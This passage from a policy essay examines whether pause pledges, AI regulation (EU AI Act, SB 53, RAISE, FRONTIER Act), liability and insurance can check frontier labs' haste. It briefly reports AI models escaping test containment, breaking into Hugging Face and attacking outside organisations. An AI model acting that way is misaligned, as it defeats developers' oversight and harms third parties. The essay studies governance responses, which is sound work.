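The loss ends if the lab catches up, but the lab may not catch up. Customers who have built their software around a rival's model have reason to stay with it, and investors may move their money too. Labs also use their newest models in their own work, so keeping one from staff could delay its successor. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* points to strategic rivalry between the United States and China, which adds pressure that does not appear in any company's accounts. If a lab permanently loses its position because of a month's delay, the cost could be many times $700 million. Executives have to guess how large the loss would be, and those who fear the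 worst will find even a short delay hard to accept.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

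Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy instead has recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with provision for external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic might still consider a pause, depending on what its rivals are doing.

Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

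The second justification GovAI described was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because that conclusion could force it to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thought this pressure was real but did not believe it had led the company to make unreasonable judgements, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

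This is a serious argument, and a weaker promise might lead to franker reports. But Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. If a finding of danger may cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, the company's own employees should not be the ones to make it.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get a different impression. In the LessWrong replies to Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy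 v3*, wrote that many outsiders now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not to let it interfere much with its business plans.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that labs would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". According to Model Republic, they argued that the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, which is close to what they expected but doesn't show that investors demanded it.

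On either reading, the promise was weak when judged by the previous section's durability questions. It did not bind rivals, and Anthropic could withdraw it when keeping it became expensive. The company's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the change, so a pause would soon have cost it much more. Still, removing the promise is different from training a model that the old policy would have stopped.

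### The review of July 2026

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

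The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It relied mostly on public documents and news reports, plus a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, though one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

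The reviewers' views may have affected the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the method penalises developers who let customers download and adapt their models. The institute acknowledged that it could not verify what companies reported. These problems cast more doubt on the letter grades than on the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing successive versions of the frameworks.

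The institute also found that labs were publishing fuller risk management frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. At the same time, the labs were giving up the voluntary promises most likely to stop them from selling a product.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On 7 August, a month after the review, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its *Preparedness Framework*. This level includes being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Once a model reaches a Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, and not just before release. OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI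 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also extended its automated monitoring, which needed extra computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

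The framework was only part of the reason for OpenAI's pause. In July, models that OpenAI was evaluating had escaped containment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI cited this incident alongside the warning about Astra and wrote that it needed to go beyond its current framework. Its leaders can also reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, so the pause depended on whether they were willing to accept the cost.

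OpenAI slowed down while it was behind in revenue, its losses were growing, and investors were complaining about Anthropic's lead. In the racing experiment described earlier, by contrast, players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up. Liu reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, within five weeks of its warning. Some online commenters Liu described asked how outsiders could verify that the safeguards were ready. Others suspected marketing, or worried that labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

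The pause also came within weeks of a serious incident, when pressure for safety is usually strongest, as it was at NASA after Challenger. OpenAI paused training again in September after another model escaped from a restricted environment (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Both pauses show that a lab under heavy commercial pressure can stop when something has just gone wrong. The extra monitoring will be a harder test, because OpenAI has to keep it running through months without incidents, when managers could free a lot of computing capacity by cutting it back.

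## Can binding regulation keep its force?

OpenAI's managers decide how long to keep the extra monitoring they introduced in August 2026. A law could remove that choice. A lab cannot repeal a law that has become inconvenient, and its competitors must obey it too, so regulation avoids two weaknesses of Anthropic's promise to pause. But legislators can set a penalty lower than the cost of obeying, and an agency can gradually stop enforcing a good rule.

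### What a rule needs in order to deter

A rule keeps steady pressure on companies only if it is clear enough that people can tell when a company has broken it. Officials also need a way to find violations, such as inspections, compulsory reports or tips from employees, and violations must carry a penalty. The agency enforcing the rule needs enough staff to keep looking and to bring cases year after year. A government can take those staff away by cutting the agency's budget, without changing the law.

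The economist Gary Becker set out the logic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes a violation, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the violation.

Suppose releasing a model a month before the rules allow gains a lab $700 million, roughly the previous section's estimate for a company of Anthropic's size. A $1.5 billion fine will deter the lab only if it sees more than a 47% chance of having to pay, and a $1 million fine will not deter it even if it is certain to be caught.

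A regulator that can order the model off the market may also take back the lab's gain. If the regulator takes back the whole gain, the lab profits only when it isn't caught, and the condition for deterrence becomes p × F > (1 − p) × G. The chance of detection needed falls to 32% for the larger fine but is still 99.9% for the $1 million fine, so the power to withdraw a model makes up for a trivial fine only if the regulator catches almost every violation.

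Real companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, and many obey the law as a matter of course. The fuller frameworks noted in the *AI Safety Index* appeared before the European Commission could fine anyone.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the widest powers over frontier models of any law now in force. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, providers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft.

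These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of what companies must disclose goes to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public.

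Within ten weeks of gaining these powers, the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient. It was interested in two incidents from the summer: OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and a test in which an Anthropic model reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations.

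By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to the Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The investigations may fail on a point of law. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Act therefore did not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but a lab could answer that it meant its test to stay inside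 a closed environment. If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same kind of gap as BP's reforms, with firm rules for the models that companies sell and weak ones for the models they are still developing.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on every new frontier model by its release. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The large companies must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation,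 an amount the largest labs earn in minutes.

SB 53 turns a lab's published promises into legal obligations but lets the lab decide what to promise. A lab can remove a pause commitment from its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The lab also chooses the wording, which can make violations hard to prove. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was ambiguous.

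The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's law. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition, brought most of the text into line with California's, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once the law takes effect in January 2027. California gave the work of administering its law to existing officials, while New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of supervising banks and insurers.

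Neither state can keep a model off the market under these laws. Officials can make a lab explain its precautions and can fine it for ignoring them. Journalists, customers and legislators can then act on what they learn.

### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in Congress on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes a co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointing to an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week.

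The bill gives larger developers more duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and notify the government of serious incidents. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, must also publish a framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. Once its spending reaches $10 billion and its revenue $5 billion, the developer must hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

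The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have federal officials set minimum contents for the frameworks, which California does not do, so a lab could not pass its audit by promising very little. It would also require developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, require verification reports at least every six months, and cover models that a lab uses only internally. Ordinary violations would each cost up to $1 million a day. Over months, that would add up to far more than California can charge, but it is well below the roughly $22 million a day that a delay might cost Anthropic. Prosecutors could also ask a court for an injunction, and a lab that defied one would risk penalties beyond the fine.

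The strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that a discussion draft released by the same sponsors in June gave no agency a veto over releases, so the power to stop a model was added only in the second version.

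The July text of the bill would also have preempted state law, meaning that federal law would override it. States would have been barred from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, pointed out that nothing tied this ban to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the ban could survive, and nobody would be regulating these matters.

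Trade groups have argued for a single national rulebook because state laws differ. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster growth, but the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI. Opponents fear that a weak federal law would replace strong state ones. Twenty organisations signed a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking for government-set standards, compulsory audits, and freedom for states to go further.

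Trahan moved towards that position in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, under her updated summary, state laws with stronger protections than the federal law would remain in force. She had not yet released the full text. OpenAI had already endorsed parts of the July bill, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not previously supported a federal audit requirement.

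None of this is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September and that none had reached the floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What officials can stop | What they can only bring to light | Largest penalty |
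| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Sale of a model in the EU | Test results, risks and incidents, mostly to the regulator alone | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | In force | No model | Frameworks, reports on new models, incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No model | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
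| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Development, release or internal use, in an emergency | Audit findings, incidents, risks from internal use | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### Nineteen days without two models

In early June 2026, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). The order called for government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic put them back on the market on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

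Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's system amounted to licensing in practice. A lab may refuse a voluntary review, but after 12 June every lab knew that officials could take its best product off the market. Applicants for a licence can normally read the criteria, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

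The episode shows the appeal of discretionary power. Commerce stopped two frontier models within days of the executive order, something no state law allows and the Commission has not attempted. Officials can also respond to dangers that no legislator foresaw. But they have to decide to act each time, and they may not if an election has changed their priorities or a lab has friends in the White House. They may also act for reasons that have little to do with safety. A lab that cannot tell what will trigger an order has little guidance on which precautions to take.

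A standing rule applies until someone repeals it. This was the strength of SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine programme, which automatically restricted boats without certification. No American rule restricts frontier models automatically in this way. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to stop a model, but would fix the grounds, the time limits and the right to a hearing. It would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, although it might still find other grounds for using them.

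### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a government licence, and officials would have to persuade a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before they could block it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend the model at once and defend the decision afterwards. Having to go to court first could matter a great deal if a model were already breaking into other companies' systems.

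There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, since the June orders to Anthropic had shown how abruptly an official could shut down a company's main product. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic says it wants regulation, yet it was proposing to make the government's strongest power harder to use. Legislators who rely on labs for technical advice will often face similar proposals.

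### Do inspections change what companies do?

It is hard to measure whether inspections work, because inspectors usually visit the workplaces with the worst problems. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this difficulty by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency had assigned at random among employers in hazardous industries. It compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

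Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers followed employers for about four years after the inspection, so the drop was more than a brief reaction to the visit. They detected no loss of jobs or sales, and inspected companies were no more likely to close.

This is unusually good evidence that enforcement can reduce harm at a tolerable cost. But it concerns common injuries, and BP's falling injury rates had been little guide to the risk of an explosion. Nobody could run a similar experiment on AI catastrophes, because with only a few labs and very rare disasters, researchers would have too few cases to count.

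The criminologist Lawrence Sherman found a less durable effect when police suddenly stepped up enforcement. His *Police Crackdowns* (1990) reviewed 18 case studies, covering offences such as drink-driving, drug dealing and illegal parking. Offending fell at first in 15 of them, but in most of the longer crackdowns the effect soon began to fade, sometimes even though the police kept up their efforts. Sherman suggested that people overestimate their chance of arrest when a crackdown begins and correct their estimate with experience. The p in the deterrence condition is therefore the probability as people perceive it.

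The same misjudgement can help the police after a crackdown ends. In five of the cases, offending stayed low for a while because people did not know that the risk had fallen. Sherman therefore proposed short crackdowns that moved unpredictably from place to place, so that each would end before offenders had learned the true risk. These were case studies without random assignment, and corporate lawyers may not learn about the risk of enforcement the way drivers do. But the pattern resembles Rasmussen's fading campaign, and it gives the AI Office a reason not to judge its own effect by how carefully labs behave during its first investigations.

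Because only a few companies train frontier models, an AI regulator could watch all of them all the time, unlike the police or workplace inspectors, who cannot watch everyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar by stationing resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. With permanent access, the probability of catching a violation could be high enough for moderate fines to deter companies, provided that the inspectors understood what they saw.

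### How regulators lose their strength

The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, was short of money when it most needed to grow. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the spill, the agency's budget reached its lowest point in 1996, just as companies were moving into deep water. The agency also collected billions of dollars a year in royalties from the companies it inspected, which gave the government a reason to keep them drilling. After the spill, the Interior Department assigned inspections and royalty collection to separate bodies.

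Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery because officials depend on companies for technical knowledge, meet company staff far more often than the public, and may hope to work for the companies later. The risk is high in AI, where labs pay much more than governments and much of the knowledge about the newest models never leaves the companies.

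Even honest and well-funded regulators may relax if nothing goes wrong. *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, the supplement to a paper on man-made disasters, describes a simulation of how this might happen. Engineers learn from the frequent failures of a new technology, so failures become rarer. The regulator then perceives less risk, trusts the operator more, and cooperates by agreeing to smaller safety buffers. In the model, the target buffer shrinks in proportion to this cooperation and disappears when cooperation reaches its maximum. The operator also drifts towards higher output. A disaster happens when the likelihood of a dangerous event exceeds what the remaining buffer can absorb.

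When failures are rare, an industry also has less reason to revise its standards and does so less often, while new materials and new uses make the old standards less relevant. The modellers chose these relationships, including the proportionality between trust and cooperation, rather than estimating them from the records of actual agencies.

Frontier AI had no such quiet period in 2026, so its regulators have little excuse for complacency yet. Their standards could still go out of date, because labs release new models every few months and an agency may need a year or more to change a rule. New agencies can also start weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the bill relies heavily on a new official but creates the post in a single line of the definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the main rules and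 set up the reporting systems.

### Making a rule last

One way to protect a regulator's budget is to charge the companies it regulates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its costs from fees, which makes cutting its budget less tempting, although Congress still sets the total. The FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only the cost of keeping a register of developers. The June draft would have given the federal AI standards centre $100 million a year, equal to about 13 hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Unlike a fixed sum, a levy on revenue or computing would rise as the industry grows.

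Fees can put pressure on a regulator if companies expect something in return. In 1992, American drug companies began paying the Food and Drug Administration to review their products, and the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed some of the data. An AI regulator could charge fees without promising faster decisions.

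Automatic review dates help with frozen standards by making officials revisit rules even when no accident has prompted them. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of the minimum contents of safety frameworks every year, and of the thresholds that determine which companies it covers every two years, but officials could only raise those thresholds. This limit is odd because the bill also directs officials to consider gains in efficiency. More efficient training lets a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing, so the computing threshold would need to come down.

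A review date is safer than an expiry date because a rule stays in force after a review unless someone changes it. The main transparency and audit duties in the June draft would have ended after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but its supporters then have to win the whole argument again, perhaps after three years without a disaster.

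Legislators can also impose a general duty, which states the result a company must achieve and leaves the method open. Since 1970, American employers have had to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, whether or not OSHA has written a rule about them. Article 55 of the AI Act similarly requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks. Such a duty can cover a model that nobody had imagined when the law passed, so it does not go out of date as easily as a list of required tests.

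The flexibility makes a general duty harder to enforce. To win a case under the American clause, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that it could feasibly have been reduced. Both are hard to prove when the danger is new. A regulator making a similar case against a lab would need its own evidence about a model that few people outside the company had tested.

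## Would liability and insurance make haste expensive?

People harmed by an AI model can sue its developer, as regulators can, and a developer that expects to lose such cases has a financial reason to prevent the harm. Insurers can add to this pressure because they lose money when a customer is careless. Liability already costs AI companies money for common, moderate harms. It is a much weaker threat when the damage could exceed everything a company owns, and insurers have so far mostly avoided covering that risk.

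### How liability pays for care

Suppose a lab would have to pay $1 billion if one of its models caused a certain accident, which has a 10% chance of happening each year. Spending $10 million on monitoring would cut the chance to 6%, a second $10 million would cut it to 4%, and a third to 3.5%. The first step saves the lab $40 million a year in expected damages, the second $20 million, and the third only $5 million. A lab that cares only about money would stop after the second step. Economists call this the efficient level of care, because any further step would cost more than the harm it prevented.

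Courts can apply two main rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. A lab that meets that standard pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so negligence gives it little reason to consider whether to build a dangerous model at all. Negligence also requires a judge or jury to decide what a reasonable lab would have done, which is hard when the technology is a few months old and the best evidence is often what other labs do.

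Under either rule, victims have to prove that the model caused the harm. Someone who dies after months of conversation with a chatbot may have had other troubles. After a cyberattack, investigators may not know which model the attackers used, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it. If victims can prove their case only half the time, the lab's expected damages fall by half. Delay weakens the deterrent further. To a company that wants a 15% annual return on its money, a $1 billion judgment ten years away costs about $250 million today, and the managers who took the risk may have left by then.

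### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause. The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so they have no more reason to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one.

The same thing can happen to a very large company. Suppose a lab worth $1.75 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm to society is $5 billion a year, but the lab can lose at most its whole value, so its own expected loss is only $1.75 billion a year. Suppose also that a safety measure costing $1.5 billion a year would halve the risk.

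| Expected yearly cost | Without the measure | With the measure, including its price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To society | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| To the lab under strict liability | $1.75 billion | $2.375 billion |
| To the lab under negligence, if courts require the measure | $1.75 billion | $1.5 billion |

The measure saves society $2.5 billion in expected harm. It saves a strictly liable lab only $0.875 billion, so the lab declines it.

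Under negligence, the lab would take the measure, because doing so would free it from liability altogether. Shavell found that negligence generally copes better with judgment-proof companies for this reason. Richard MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) reached the opposite ranking by assuming that care costs money and so leaves the company with less to lose. That makes little difference in this example, where the measure costs less than 0.1% of the lab's value. A larger difficulty is that the lab must be confident that a court would require this particular measure and accept it as sufficient, and frontier AI has no standard that establishes either.

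A lab worth less than $1.5 trillion would decline the measure under either rule. Liability therefore deters companies least when they have little to lose, and these may include the ones that have fallen behind and are most tempted to hurry.

Market value also overstates what a lab could pay, because its shares would collapse after a disaster. A company can reduce its exposure by putting its risky business in a subsidiary with few assets. When Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, shippers and cargo owners quickly began looking for ways to reduce their own liability.

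Whether labs are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than $100 billion in costs or more than a million deaths. These figures summarise opinions, not measured frequencies.

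Anthropic might be able to pay for $100 billion of damage from its cash, investments and available credit, though lenders could withdraw the credit. No lab could pay for a million deaths. American agencies value a life at about $13 million when they weigh the benefits of safety rules, so the harm would come to about $13 trillion.

### Suits over everyday harms

Most of the prominent injury suits so far concern chatbots and individual users. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, along with its founders and Google, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, so she could argue that its design was defective. The parties later settled, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison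 Dupré, 2026).

OpenAI now faces the most suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints filed on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Florida had brought a similar case in June. Four others came from individuals represented by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already filed a dozen cases against the company. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that one of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

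Plaintiffs have also sued over other kinds of harm. One suit alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman in North Carolina plan her husband's murder (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). Another concerns a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The parents of a 13-year-old who allegedly used AI to plan suicide have sued Google (Euronews' *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide*, 2026). Courts have not yet settled how much responsibility a developer bears for what a user does.

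The lawsuits may already have changed products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his suicide. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations that November. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

This kind of litigation has some strengths as a check on haste. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually take a share of what they win, so their work doesn't depend on a government budget. A company with more users is likely to harm more people, and a richer company is a more attractive target, so the pressure tends to grow with the business. A suit can also force a company to hand over internal documents. But somebody has to be hurt first, and the company may fix only the problem it was sued over. Stronger protections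 for teenagers, for example, do little to stop a model from escaping its test environment. The states' October suits go somewhat further by citing the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa's includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The largest known settlement by an AI developer did not concern safety. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Copyright law, unlike injury law, sets a range of damages that courts can award without proof of financial loss. Because that range applies to each work, Anthropic risked enormous damages at trial.

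Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures suggesting that running costs were the main problem. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Still, anyone with a pending claim must now compete with its other creditors. This is a small-scale example of the judgment-proof problem, and it arose from ordinary business losses rather than a catastrophe.

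### Attempts to change the law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make claims easier in Europe. It extends strict liability to defective software, including AI, for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to ease fault-based claims in AI cases.

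In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over unsafe designs or missing warnings. A Rhode Island bill from the same year was closer to strict liability. It would have made developers liable for injuries their models caused to non-users, if a human who did the same thing would have been liable. Neither bill would solve the judgment-proof problem, because a company without enough money to cover the damages still couldn't pay them.

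### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can make liability work better or worse. It creates moral hazard, because people take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers try to counter this. They can charge careless customers more, make customers pay part of each loss, monitor them, refuse to cover them, or require safety practices as a condition of cover. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but his article discusses at length cases where insurers failed.

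Insurance had an early success with steam boilers, which exploded often in the nineteenth century. In 1866 a group in Hartford, Connecticut, who believed that most explosions were preventable founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The company spent a large share of its premiums on inspecting the boilers it covered, and it profited when its inspectors found a corroded plate before the boiler burst.

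Boilers suited this approach because an inspector could see many of the faults, and frequent accidents showed which ones mattered. Each explosion was also a separate loss that the insurer could afford. But insurers could not protect people from uninsured boilers, and explosions remained common into the twentieth century. Massachusetts introduced compulsory boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton. Engineers published a national code in 1915, and many states eventually let insurers' inspectors enforce their boiler laws.

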